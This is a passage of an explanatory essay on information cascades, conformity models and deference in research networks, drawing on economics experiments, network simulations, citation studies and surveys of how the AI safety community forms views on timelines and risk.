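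Finally, everyone in these models decides once, in an order they can't choose, but real researchers can wait. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the best-informed person would then tend to go first, because she gains least by waiting for others. As in Alma's case, that could make an early cascade more likely. Researchers can also change their minds later, although it is hard to leave an agenda after three years of work.

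Banerjee points out that a group can do better if its first few members can't see what the others choose. If eleven researchers decide separately and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time, and everyone after them can follow it. But each of the eleven does slightly worse than they would have by copying.

### Why one public result can end a cascade

In the pilot-study example, a researcher whose own pilot went badly still joins because she thinks the agenda has a 57% chance of being promising. Suppose someone then publishes a negative result that everyone can read. If its accuracy is slightly above 57%, it lowers her estimate below 50%, and she stays out. Someone whose pilot went well still joins. Decisions once again depend on private evidence, so later researchers can learn from them. A single public result weaker than one researcher's pilot can therefore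 end a cascade of a thousand people, because the cascade rested only on the decisions of one early pair.

After a cascade breaks, the group may settle on the same answer again, but regular public evidence makes the correct answer much more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when each person's private signal is 75% accurate, 81% of groups are in the correct cascade by the thousandth person. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises that to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

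One of the paper's possible real cases involves 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village. In 1945, none of them planted a new hybrid seed that yielded three times as much as the old one. By 1947, 60% did, but two years later only 3% did, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid maize tasted worse. This rise and fall resembles a cascade, but the growers may just have tried the seed, eaten the maize and disliked it, without relying much on one another.

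Reputational cascades become harder to break as they grow, because each new supporter adds to the pressure to conform, whereas an information cascade is no stronger with a thousand members than with three. If a respectable negative result about a popular agenda leads researchers to reconsider openly, they may have been in an information cascade. If they discuss the result only in private, fear of penalties is a better explanation. This contrast assumes, however, that people in an information cascade know how little evidence supports it. Those who mistake a thousand copied conclusions for a thousand independent judgements will dismiss the negative result.

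### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the best-known test of the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). They used two urns, one with two light balls and a dark one, the other with two dark balls and a light one. In each round they picked an urn at random without revealing which. Six participants then took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back, and announce a guess about the urn, which paid $2 if correct. A guess based on a single draw would be right two times out of three. In rounds where the draws made a cascade possible, one formed roughly 70% of the time, and some of these cascades led participants to the wrong urn.

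The participants may not have reasoned as the theory assumes. Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested this in a follow-up experiment, *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, and found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their participants' choices much better than rational updating did. Both rules lead to the same guess whenever a person's own draw agrees with the earlier announcements, so an experiment can appear to confirm the theory even if many participants are ignoring one another.

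Later experiments showed more clearly that people tend to copy others too little. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 experiments and used the actual results to work out when following others would have earned participants more. To maximise her winnings, a participant should go against her own signal whenever it is more likely wrong than right. The average participant did so only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most participants failed to do it.

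The bias is real but probably smaller than that. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's article, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected that he had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the draws that occurred, although the experimenters knew the true accuracy. They used the true values to analyze a largely overlapping set of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people.

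| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being wrong at which half the people abandon their own signal | 68% | 61% |
| Share who follow others when that is the better choice | 44% | 60% |

In the corrected analysis, people followed their own signal 92% of the time when that was the better choice. They earned 93% of the available money in those situations and 87% when they should have followed others, so their reluctance to follow others didn't cost them much.

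It may even have helped the people after them, because a participant who sticks to her own signal reveals it. The diner in Banerjee's queue could have sent everyone to restaurant B this way. Carla, with a bad pilot and a 57% chance that the agenda is promising, is below the corrected 61% threshold, so the average participant in her place would have stayed out, and Dev would have learned something from that. Real groups should therefore fall into wrong cascades less often than the formula predicts.

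In these experiments, though, participants usually had evidence of about the same quality, and nobody had a reputation. A junior researcher who disagrees with a famous one may give way much more quickly than a student who disagrees with a stranger about an urn. Field evidence also suggests that people sometimes copy too much. The 2021 review by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites an experiment in which finance professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' mistakes instead of their own signals, and a study of patients who refused good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

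### Whether observers notice

In earlier experiments with urns, observers mostly didn't discount a consensus that came from copying. They trusted a unanimous group just as much when its members had heard one another's guesses as when each had guessed privately. When experimenters showed them both procedures and asked which was more informative, a quarter had no preference and the rest split about evenly.

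Richardson, Davis and Keil, in *Agenda setting and The Emperor’s New Clothes*, suspected that people would do better with a more familiar situation. Participants read about a five-person team choosing between a yellow model aeroplane and a blue one. Four members privately preferred blue, but the one who preferred yellow voted first. Some participants read that this first voter was very popular, and others read nothing about his status.

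When he was popular, 88 of 118 participants expected at least one teammate to switch to yellow in public, and 52 expected all four to switch. When participants knew nothing about his status, only 46 of 120 expected anyone to switch. In both versions, about three-quarters expected all four teammates to still prefer blue privately.

Speaking order also mattered. In another experiment, the lone supporter of yellow voted last, and almost everyone expected the team to choose blue, whether or not he was popular. In a third experiment, participants saw five votes for yellow without learning what anyone privately thought. They still believed yellow was probably the better design, but they were less confident if the first speaker was popular, by about 1.4 points on a 20-point scale.

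Richardson and colleagues conclude that people can diagnose information cascades, but their results are better evidence that people can diagnose preference falsification, since most participants expected the teammates to vote against beliefs they still held. The participants were predicting the behaviour of characters in a story, so the experiments don't show how real teams vote. Together with the urn studies, the experiments suggest that observers become suspicious when everyone agrees with somebody powerful, but much less so when ordinary colleagues have sincerely copied one another.

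### Which research decisions fit the model

Hiring fits the cascade model well because an employer makes a yes-or-no decision, can often see from a CV which organisations have already accepted the applicant, and rarely learns why. Bikhchandani and colleagues made the same point in 1992 about new professors, who can become stars because the first few universities to show interest attract the rest. There is also field evidence for the opposite effect, in which employers treat gaps in a CV as a sign that others have turned the applicant down. In AI safety, a place on a selective fellowship could start a cascade of this kind. Later employers can reasonably count the fellowship in an applicant's favour, but it becomes a problem if they count it so heavily that their own interviews and work tests no longer affect the decision.

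Grant-making is similar if funders know about one another's refusals. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a paper that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who learns this will lean towards rejection, even if he rather likes the paper.

The choice of a research agenda fits the cascade model less well. Joining one is a coarse, public decision and a large commitment, and Banerjee gave academics' attraction to "hot" topics as an example of herding. But he also noted that academia rewards being first, which discourages copying. When he added a larger prize for the first person to find the right option, people needed to see a bigger crowd before they would ignore their own leads, though they still herded if the later prizes were nearly as large. A popular agenda also offers jobs, software and experienced mentors. A researcher might join interpretability for these reasons without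 taking its popularity as evidence that it will work.

One way to look for cascades in AI safety is to compare the research agendas of separate groups that read the same papers. If the groups settled on different agendas, that would point to copying or local pressure instead of shared evidence. Medicine had a similar pattern with tonsillectomies, which surgeons routinely performed on children for decades without good evidence that they helped. In 1938, the tonsillectomy rate was half the national rate in some English regions and three times the national rate in others, and the only explanation anyone could find was local medical opinion.

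The cascade model closely fits yes-or-no endorsements, such as signing a one-sentence statement, when people can see who has already signed. It fits poorly when organisers collect signatures privately and publish them all at once, because people who sign before publication can't react to one another's decisions.

The cascade model fits long written arguments worst, and the AI safety community produces many of them. A forty-page post about how an AI system might deceive its developers gives its reasons, so a reader can accept the first half and reject the second. Published probabilities also reveal more than a yes or a no. Members of the community have also long known about the danger of cascades. LessWrong's reference page *Information Cascades* lists posts on the subject going back more than fifteen years, including one about a tool that hides the author names and vote counts on comments.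 The page defines cascades more broadly than economists do, covering any case in which people update on one another's beliefs and the resulting view reinforces itself.

Written debate protects the community better when more people read the arguments. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that even physicists can't examine the evidence for every major theory, so they accept many theories because others have, and the reputation of a theory's first supporters matters. The same must be true of an interpretability researcher who holds a view about AI policy mainly because colleagues she respects hold it. She could read the arguments, but if she sees only the authors' names and conclusions, she has no more to go on than Carla did.

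## How research networks settle on wrong answers: models and evidence from other sciences

In an information cascade, people see one another's decisions but not the evidence behind them. Scientists usually publish their evidence, which should make them less prone to cascades, but they can still settle on a wrong answer because a researcher's opinion also determines which experiment she runs next. If everyone reads the same discouraging result and drops an idea, nobody runs the later experiments that might have shown it was right.

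### Why sharing every result can mislead a group

The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrated this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) with four medical researchers. They know how well the existing treatment works, but not whether a new one is better or worse. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment that seems more promising, so only Farid, at 51%, and Elena, at 66%, test the new one.

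The new treatment is better, but each experiment has only a 60% chance of favouring it. This time both experiments go against it, which happens 16% of the time. An unfavourable result multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. Elena's own result lowers her estimate from 66% to 56%, and on that result alone she would run another experiment. Then she hears about Farid's result, which lowers her estimate to 46%, and she gives up on the new treatment. The other three are even more doubtful. Work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one, so all four permanently believe that the new treatment is probably not better.

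To see how much separation can help, suppose Elena has a colleague who also starts at 66%. Each gives up once the unfavourable results she knows about outnumber the favourable ones by two. A researcher working alone eventually gives up with probability (0.4/0.6)², or 44%. If the two share every result, they always hold the same opinion, so they both give up 44% of the time. If they work separately, both give up only 20% of the time (0.44²). In the other 80% of cases, at least one of them carries on until she is almost certain, and she can then show the other her data. But separation is slower, since two people who pool their results need about half as many rounds to become almost certain.

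Zollman took a general model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal and simulated larger groups. In a "cycle", the researchers form a ring and each sees only her two neighbors' results. A "wheel" is a cycle in which one researcher is also connected to everyone else. In a "complete" network, everyone sees everyone's results. He ran each simulation 10,000 times. At every group size he studied, the cycle found the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. The order was reversed for speed, with the complete network fastest.

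Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six people. Density, the share of possible connections that exist, predicted reliability better than any other common measure. Unequal connections made no difference, so the wheel's problem was its number of links, not having one person in the middle. He also compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results for the new treatment, four times as many people switched treatments in the complete network as in the most reliable one. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing it in the next round.

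In this model, the group can fail only by dropping a good new treatment too early. If the new treatment is worse, the people who test it eventually find out, and the group always returns to the old one. The model can therefore explain why a close-knit community neglects a promising alternative, but not why it keeps investing in an approach that repeatedly produces bad results.

Something similar may have happened with stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected since the 1870s that bacteria caused them. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in samples from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Most researchers then concentrated on stomach acid for a generation, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found the bacterium, a discovery that won them a Nobel Prize in 2005. If fewer people had read Palmer's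 study, more researchers might have kept looking for bacteria. But this example is easy to pick in hindsight, and a fair count would include the bad ideas that widely read negative studies rightly ended.

Stubbornness can also keep researchers from abandoning an idea too soon. When researchers in a later version of the model started with very strong opinions, the complete network became the most reliable, because a short run of bad luck no longer persuaded everyone at once. Researchers who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Disagreement helps when it lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

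### How hard the problem has to be

In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher treated a batch of 1,000 patients per round. With a difference this small, about 46% of the batches given the new treatment have fewer than 500 successes, which makes it look worse than the old one. If the new treatment worked 53% of the time, only about 3% of its batches would have fewer than 500 successes.

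Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with other values. With six researchers and a success rate of 51%, the cycle was right only about two percentage points more often than the complete network. This advantage disappeared at 53%, and it also shrank when researchers collected more data per round or the group was larger. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network was right 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100%, but the complete network took an average of 20 rounds to reach the right answer, compared with 1,977 for the cycle.

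The advantage of sparse networks, which Rosenstock and colleagues call the Zollman effect, requires a small group, little data and options that are hard to tell apart. The simulations in *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) fit this pattern. Groups settled on the wrong answer only in isolated cases, all of them in the complete network and on the more difficult problems. More connections can help, however, if the model is changed so that researchers regularly try the option they consider worse, or so that some participants are biased and only want to win converts.

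Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that reducing communication is poor advice. A group that can collect more data should do that instead. If it can't, its members still need each other's results, so some of them should deliberately test the option that looks worse. This seems right, but it places a burden on those members. In Zollman's example, Elena would have to spend another year on a treatment she now expects to fail, mostly for other people's benefit.

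In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, Zollman (2025) now also argues that the value of diversity depends on how difficult the problem is. The review cites several laboratory experiments in which people searched for good solutions to a puzzle while seeing some or all of the others' attempts. Groups whose members saw only some of the attempts sometimes did better because they tried more varied solutions. These experiments support the general idea, but they are weak evidence about decade-long research programmes because the puzzles take only an afternoon.

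Technical questions in AI safety are often on the easy side of this divide, because a researcher can run an experiment on a language model thousands of times and other teams can repeat it within weeks. Whether a whole research agenda will make much more powerful systems safe is on the hard side. Only a few teams work on a typical agenda, results are rare, and the best agenda may be only slightly better than the next. The model also fits these questions badly because it assumes that researchers agree on what counts as a success, as Elena and Farid do, so their results can be combined. Two researchers who disagree about what a future AI system will be like may read the same experiment differently, one as good news and the other as bad.

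### What a wish to conform adds

The researchers in Zollman's model always work on whatever they believe is best, but real researchers may not. Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century doctor, had overseen a smallpox inoculation in Turkey and knew that the method worked, but back in England he hesitated to perform it in front of other physicians.

Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, use Maitland's case to introduce a model in which scientists also want to do what their neighbours do. A scientist chooses between methods A and B. If *a* of her neighbours used A in the last round and *b* used B, her expected payoffs are:

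- for A: k(a − b) + E(A)
- for B: k(b − a) + E(B)

E is the success rate she expects from each method, and *k* measures how much she cares about conforming. She chooses B only if

E(B) − E(A) > 2k(a − b).

Suppose A works 50% of the time and B works 55%, and she knows both figures exactly. The left side is then 0.05. If *k* is 0.1 and just one more of her neighbours uses A than B, the right side is 0.2, so she uses A although she knows that B is better. She uses B only if at least half of her neighbours do. If *k* is 0.0005, the right side is only 0.009 even with nine neighbours using A, so she uses B.

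Scientists in this model still share their data honestly, but conformity changes which data they collect. Weatherall and O'Connor simulated groups of ten in randomly connected networks, with the same success rates of 50% and 55%.

| Outcome | No wish to conform (k = 0) | Strong wish to conform (k = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same method and privately prefers it | 100% | 16% |
| Everyone uses the same method, but at least one privately prefers the other | 0% | 83% |
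| The group stays split between the methods | 0% | 1% |
| Everyone uses the better method | 96% | 55% |

An outsider who saw only the scientists' actions would see unanimity in nearly every run of both versions. In the second version, that unanimity would be only slightly better than a coin toss as evidence that they had chosen the best method. When there were more options and *k* was 0.5, groups did no better than random choice, settling on the best of three methods 34% of the time and the best of five 19% of the time. Without any wish to conform, they found the best of five more than 88% of the time.

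Who is connected to whom then matters more. According to the corrected text of *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023), when *k* was 0.1, scientists in a cycle still ended up with the better method 87% of the time, compared with 57% for those in a wheel. A scientist in a cycle has two neighbours, and when they disagree she can follow the evidence. The scientist at the centre of a wheel influences everyone but also faces pressure from everyone. Actual leaders may face less pressure. Princess Caroline, for example, had much less reason than Maitland to care what physicians thought, and the English nobility quickly followed her when she had her daughters inoculated in 1722.

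The model also allows lasting division. When two close-knit groups had only one link between them and the wish to conform was strong, they settled on different methods in 25% to 50% of simulations. Every member of one group may even know that the other group's method is better, but none of them switches because their immediate colleagues haven't. A safety team at an AI company could be in this position if its members accept outside criticism but work every day with people committed to the existing plan.

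None of these percentages is a forecast for a real community, since nobody has measured *k* in one. Weatherall and O'Connor treat many of the detailed results as showing only what could happen, but they found that conformity did harm under almost all the conditions they tried. The harm was smaller when the better method had a larger advantage, or when scientists occasionally ignored their neighbours and tried what they privately preferred. They are also cautious about why doctors rejected hand-washing after Ignaz Semmelweis showed in 1847 that it sharply reduced deaths in his maternity clinic. The doctors may have been conforming, but they may also have sincerely thought his explanation impossible, given the theories of disease they all accepted.

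### When people share opinions instead of data

Much discussion of AI strategy consists of stated opinions, with few data to share. Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, modelled this situation. In each round, one person receives a private piece of evidence and then publicly declares which of two claims she believes. Her payoff for declaring a claim is

αP + (1 − α)N,

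where P is the probability she gives the claim, N is the share of her neighbours who have declared it, and α is the weight she puts on honesty as opposed to agreement. People differ in α, and nobody knows anyone else's.

If all her neighbours reject a claim, a researcher whose α is 0.6 endorses it only if she is more than 83% sure of it. If they all endorse it, she endorses it too if she thinks it is at least 17% likely to be true. If they are evenly split, she says what she thinks. A researcher whose α is below 0.5 never contradicts unanimous neighbours, however sure she is.

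The listeners in this model know that speakers are under pressure to agree with their neighbours, and they allow for it. An endorsement from someone surrounded by endorsers therefore hardly changes their minds. A lone dissenter changes them a great deal, because she must have had strong evidence and care about honesty. But lone dissent is rare, so the most informative statements on average come from people whose neighbours are evenly divided.

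Mohseni and Williams proved that such a group eventually believes and declares the truth, whatever the structure of its network. Their proof assumes that private evidence can be arbitrarily strong and that some people care almost only about honesty. The result also depends on evidence continuing to arrive whatever people say. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, evidence about a method stops arriving when people stop using it, so a group can stay wrong permanently.

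How a network performs in the short run is more useful to know than its eventual outcome. Mohseni and Williams simulated 100 rounds of declarations in groups of up to 20 people. Groups arranged in a star, where everyone is connected only to one central person, always learned worst, and groups arranged in a ring learned best. Groups in a complete network, where everyone is connected to everyone else, did better when opinion was evenly split, because everyone heard both sides and felt free to speak. Near consensus, everyone in that network was under pressure to conform. A community with a few central people and a settled opinion is close to the worst case in this model.

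The model probably assumes listeners know too much, namely how strong the pressure is likely to be and who is connected to whom. A journalist who reads 30 endorsements from AI safety researchers usually knows neither, and may give each endorsement full weight. Conformity can help when people have no other way to pool what they know. Weatherall and O'Connor cite another model of Zollman's in which each person gets one private clue and then repeatedly adopts the majority view among her neighbours. The group often becomes more accurate, for the same reason that a majority vote is often more accurate than a single voter.

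### Fields that lost a leading scientist

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins less by convincing its opponents than by outliving them. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this idea in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent academic scientists who had died prematurely and compared the subfields in which each had worked with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. Deaths suit this test because their timing rarely depends on the state of the research, whereas a scientist may retire or change topic because the subject has stopped producing results.

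After a star scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the subfield. Everyone else published 8.6% more on average, according to the working-paper version of the study. Many of the additional papers came from people who had not worked in the subfield before. These papers drew on a different scientific literature and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that star scientists tend to keep control of their fields "a bit too long".

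The effect is modest. A subfield that would otherwise have received 100 papers from people outside the star's circle received about nine more. The study doesn't show that the dead scientists had been wrong, because citations measure influence, not truth. It also can't show that anyone had hidden a view. Outsiders may have expected hostile reviews, or they may have seen little point in competing with someone so far ahead. The newcomers mostly entered subfields with lower intellectual, social and financial barriers, which fits both explanations.

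One worry for a young field with few senior figures is that potential dissenters may never join it. An anonymous survey of AI safety researchers would not reach a biologist or an economist who looked at the field, decided that its leaders would not welcome her approach, and worked on something else. The leaders would have caused this self-selection.

There are good reasons to doubt the effect would be as large in AI safety. The life scientists in the study led established subfields, where outsiders needed laboratories, grants and space in journals. Anyone can post an argument about AI online, and most of the recent growth in conference papers on safety seems to come from people outside the community, who did not wait for a leader to leave. Newcomers remain scarce in strategy, however, and they are at a disadvantage there. A biologist with a new method can produce a result that her opponents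 must explain, but someone with an unfamiliar view of how AI might cause a catastrophe can usually offer only an argument.

A similar study of AI safety would have to use resignations and job changes, because too few of the field's leaders have died. This would weaken the study considerably, because senior researchers often leave an organisation when they disagree with its direction, so any change in the research afterwards might have the same cause as the departure.

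### A medical claim that grew through citation

Researchers can also misjudge the evidence because they see only the part that other papers cite. Greenberg (2009), in *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority*, studied one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The claim was that patients' muscles produce beta-amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the muscles. Greenberg, a neurologist who worked on the disease, found 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim, connected by 675 relevant citations. He then checked what each citation was supposed to support.

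Among the early papers with original data, four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to this evidence, compared with the 40% they would have received if all ten had been cited equally often. Some imbalance might be reasonable if the supportive experiments were better or came first, but this one is very large.

Greenberg called the next process amplification, in which papers with no new data on the question, such as reviews, cited the supportive experiments, and later papers cited the reviews. If ten papers cite one review that cites four experiments, a reader can trace 40 chains of support back to only four experiments. In the full network, Greenberg counted 220,553 such chains. He also found what he called invention, in which a hypothesis came to be treated as fact only because authors cited it as one. He obtained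 successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health through freedom-of-information requests and found the same distortions in them.

This looks like an information cascade, but some of it may have simpler causes. An author in a hurry may copy a citation from a review without reading the original, and a grant applicant may leave out studies that make her project look less promising. Readers can't tell from the citations alone whether an author believes the claim, privately doubts it, or has never heard of the critical papers.

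A small field is especially exposed to this. If two or three teams run all the original experiments on a question, a few influential summaries can determine which of those experiments newcomers ever read about. In AI safety, a result may pass from a paper to a company's announcement, a forum post, a podcast and a fellowship's reading list, and a caveat can disappear at any of these steps. Greenberg's method would work well for claims such as a reported rate at which a model deceives its users. Someone could collect everything that repeats the figure and check how much of it mentions the experimental conditions or any failed replications.

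But Greenberg studied only one claim, which he doubted, and he had no comparison group of claims that turned out to be true. His study shows how badly citations can mislead, but not how often. Forums also have a protection that journals lack, because critics can reply directly below a post and later readers see both. The method is less useful for the community's largest claims. A forecast that advanced AI will probably escape human control rests on a chain of arguments, so its citations may not lead back to any original data.

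### Measuring consensus from citations

Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, used citations to find out when scientists had stopped disagreeing. They reasoned that researchers mostly cite their own side during a dispute, and cite papers regardless of side once it is over. They therefore collected the papers on a question, built citation networks for successive periods, and measured how strongly each network divided into separate groups.

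The measure, called modularity, is the share of citations that stay within a group minus the share that would do so by chance. Suppose a literature has two equally large camps and 90% of citations stay within a camp. Chance would produce 50%, so modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the camps cite each other as readily as themselves, modularity is zero. Large networks tend to have higher modularity whatever their subject, so Shwed and Bearman adjusted for size.

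They first tried the method on questions that scientists had already settled, including whether smoking or coffee causes cancer (smoking does and coffee doesn't). As consensus formed, the divisions in the citation network became less important. They then applied the method to topics that were still publicly controversial, including whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism. They found three patterns over time. In some literatures, researchers settle a question and move on to a harder one. In others, they keep returning to the same question without settling it. In the third kind, there is little scientific dispute at any stage. The study compares the histories of only a few cases, so it has no single effect size and can't establish how often the method would mistake a live dispute for a settled one.

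The method appeals to outsiders because they can use it without understanding the science or trusting an expert's summary of it. But it detects agreement without showing what caused it. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, when agents had a strong wish to conform, their private disagreement usually didn't show in their actions, so an analyst would find no camps. Similarly, in the muscle disease literature that Greenberg studied, almost everyone cited the supportive papers and hardly anyone cited the critical ones, so the question could look settled to an outsider.

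The method would probably give a clearer answer about technical topics in AI safety than about strategy. Interpretability has hundreds of conference papers, enough to show whether its researchers form rival camps. Strategy and forecasting have hardly any, so the method would miss almost the whole debate. An analyst could add forum posts and treat their links as citations, but someone would have to read the posts to tell whether a writer linked to another post because she agreed with it, because she was attacking it or because a friend wrote it. Many strategic disagreements also take place in private documents and conversations, where people may be franker than in public and leave no links.

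## Deference on AI timelines and risk estimates

A pollster can ask people directly whose views on AI strategy they have copied, which is hard to tell from citations. AI timelines are a good subject for such a poll because most people in the AI safety community have a rough date in mind, but few have done the work needed to estimate one themselves.

### Whom forum users trusted in 2022

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum said whose views on AI timelines they deferred to most, second most and third most. The two most common answers were the respondent's own independent impression and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long forecasting report. Each came up at least twice as often as any of the remaining answers. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky followed, each with roughly twice as many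 mentions as anyone below these four.

The survey's organisers put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because they thought the three held views that depended on similar assumptions. Deferring to all three is therefore closer to relying on one opinion than on three independent ones.

The answers suggest that many users relied on a handful of people. That isn't quite an information cascade, because users chose whom to trust and didn't just follow whoever had decided first. The people they trusted also disagreed with each other. One respondent remembered Cotra's dates as 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's as five to seven years away, so users who copied them would have adopted different timelines.

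The same respondent suspected that they had claimed an independent impression when they really had confusion, some disagreement with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. Thinking for oneself is also admired on these forums, so even an anonymous survey may overstate how many users do it. Some of the people named less often may themselves have deferred to Cotra or Kokotajlo, which would hide further deference.

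Anyone could take the survey, so the 91 respondents may not represent forum users, let alone professional researchers. The survey also didn't measure how much weight respondents gave each person. Nobody seems to have repeated it, and the field has grown so much since 2022 that most of the people now working in it joined later.

### How many opinions a crowd is worth

Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will match the best human researchers by a certain year. Four colleagues then give her the same argument, which they all got from the same report. The argument is good enough to triple her odds, from 1:9 to 3:9, which would take her to 25%. If she treats each colleague as a separate piece of evidence, she triples her odds four times, to 81:9, and ends up at 90%.

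A standard formula shows how much a crowd of forecasters is worth when their errors are related. Let σ² be the variance of each forecaster's error and *r* the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The average of *n* forecasts then has an error variance of

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of *m* independent forecasts has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

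m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.7 are worth 10/7.3, or about 1.4 independent ones.

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If each forecaster is typically wrong by six years, the average of ten independent forecasts is typically wrong by about 1.9 years. If the forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average is typically wrong by about 5.1 years. Adding ninety more forecasters of the same kind then provides only as much information as about a twentieth of an independent forecast. One equally accurate outsider, whose errors are unrelated to the group's, would add about twenty times as much.

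Nobody has measured *r* for AI timelines. Measuring it would require many forecasts whose outcomes are already known. Even a high *r* wouldn't prove that forecasters copied each other, because ten people who each study the same misleading chart can make the same mistake without talking.

### The argument over Yudkowsky

Risk estimates are harder to check than timelines because no one would be alive to confirm a correct forecast of extinction. Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom had done the most to popularise the subject, and in 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than the estimate of any other intelligent person who had studied the question for a long time. He worried that newcomers were more frightened than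 they needed to be, partly because they deferred to Yudkowsky or to others who had deferred to him.

Garfinkel's clearest examples were old. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010, and human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he thought his own small team would probably build an AI beyond human level around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he imagined a few programmers with little computing power writing an AI that could rewrite itself. He thought it at least plausible that economic output would then grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week.

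Garfinkel had deliberately picked bad predictions, and he admitted that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He hadn't read all of the material and thought there was about a 50% chance he would want to correct something. Yudkowsky was also only about twenty when he made the first prediction. After a long discussion, Garfinkel wrote that in a second version he would either drop his general claim about how much to defer or defend it more explicitly.

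The disagreement was partly about what deference is for. One critic replied that on questions this large, deference mainly helps people decide which ideas to take seriously, and matters less for choosing a probability. On this view, someone who noticed the problem decades early deserves a lot of attention even if his probability estimates were bad. Garfinkel agreed that the two questions were separate, but his post was about the estimates. He seems right about those, since noticing a problem early and being well calibrated are different skills.

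Another of his points now looks weaker. He counted it against Yudkowsky that many researchers no longer found arguments for a very sudden takeoff convincing. By November 2026, prominent forecasters were again predicting an extremely fast takeoff, although they expected it at companies with enormous computing power rather than in a small private project. Researchers' loss of interest in the arguments was weak evidence against them, particularly if some researchers had lost interest because others had.

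Garfinkel criticised Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, under his own name, and forum users upvoted the post widely. This is evidence against any simple account in which the community suppresses dissent. But the criticism was fairly low-risk, because Yudkowsky's near-certainty was already an outlier and few of the readers depended on him for a job or a grant. The response is therefore little guide to how the same readers would have treated an attack on a major funder.

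### Who should defer, and to whom

In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, a researcher described their own past deference. If asked in 2016 why they worked on decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, they would have given a long argument about understanding and controlling future AI. They now wished they had said that they worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, it seemed interesting, and they knew mathematics. They thought many people had deferred in this way, and that as a result the field had put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build dangerous AI.

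Another participant objected that several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had been obvious at the time, and that anyone planning a career in the field could have learned enough to judge for themselves. The researcher answered that each of the big strategic questions could take a whole career. Both agreed that people had deferred too much. When the critic asked whether the researcher had deferred because of a salary from Yudkowsky's institute, the researcher said that being paid had felt like an obligation *not* to defer. This is one person's recollection, years later, but it describes someone who adopted Yudkowsky's views sincerely rather than out of fear.

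The researcher also thought that the apparent consensus on human-level AI within a decade was overconfident and partly unreal, since many people held the view only because others did. AI progress over the following year made the criticism of overconfidence look much weaker. But many people could still have been deferring to others, even if the view was correct.

Copying someone's conclusion does harm even when the conclusion is correct. *Dangers of deference* (2022), a LessWrong post, points out that people who copy a conclusion don't get the reasons for it, so they can't tell how much a new result should change their view. The post also describes how deference can spread a misleading public statement. If a respected researcher engages in preference falsification by publicly softening her view to maintain good relations, her followers may sincerely adopt the softened version.

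Someone who never deferred would have to work out everything from tariffs to vaccine safety alone. In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey (2022) argued that the right amount of deference depends on how much a person knows and how much time she will spend on the question. He thought that a newcomer with an unrelated career should give to the charities a full-time evaluator recommends, but that a person with years of experience who has found unusual opportunities herself wastes that knowledge if she gives to the established funds anyway.

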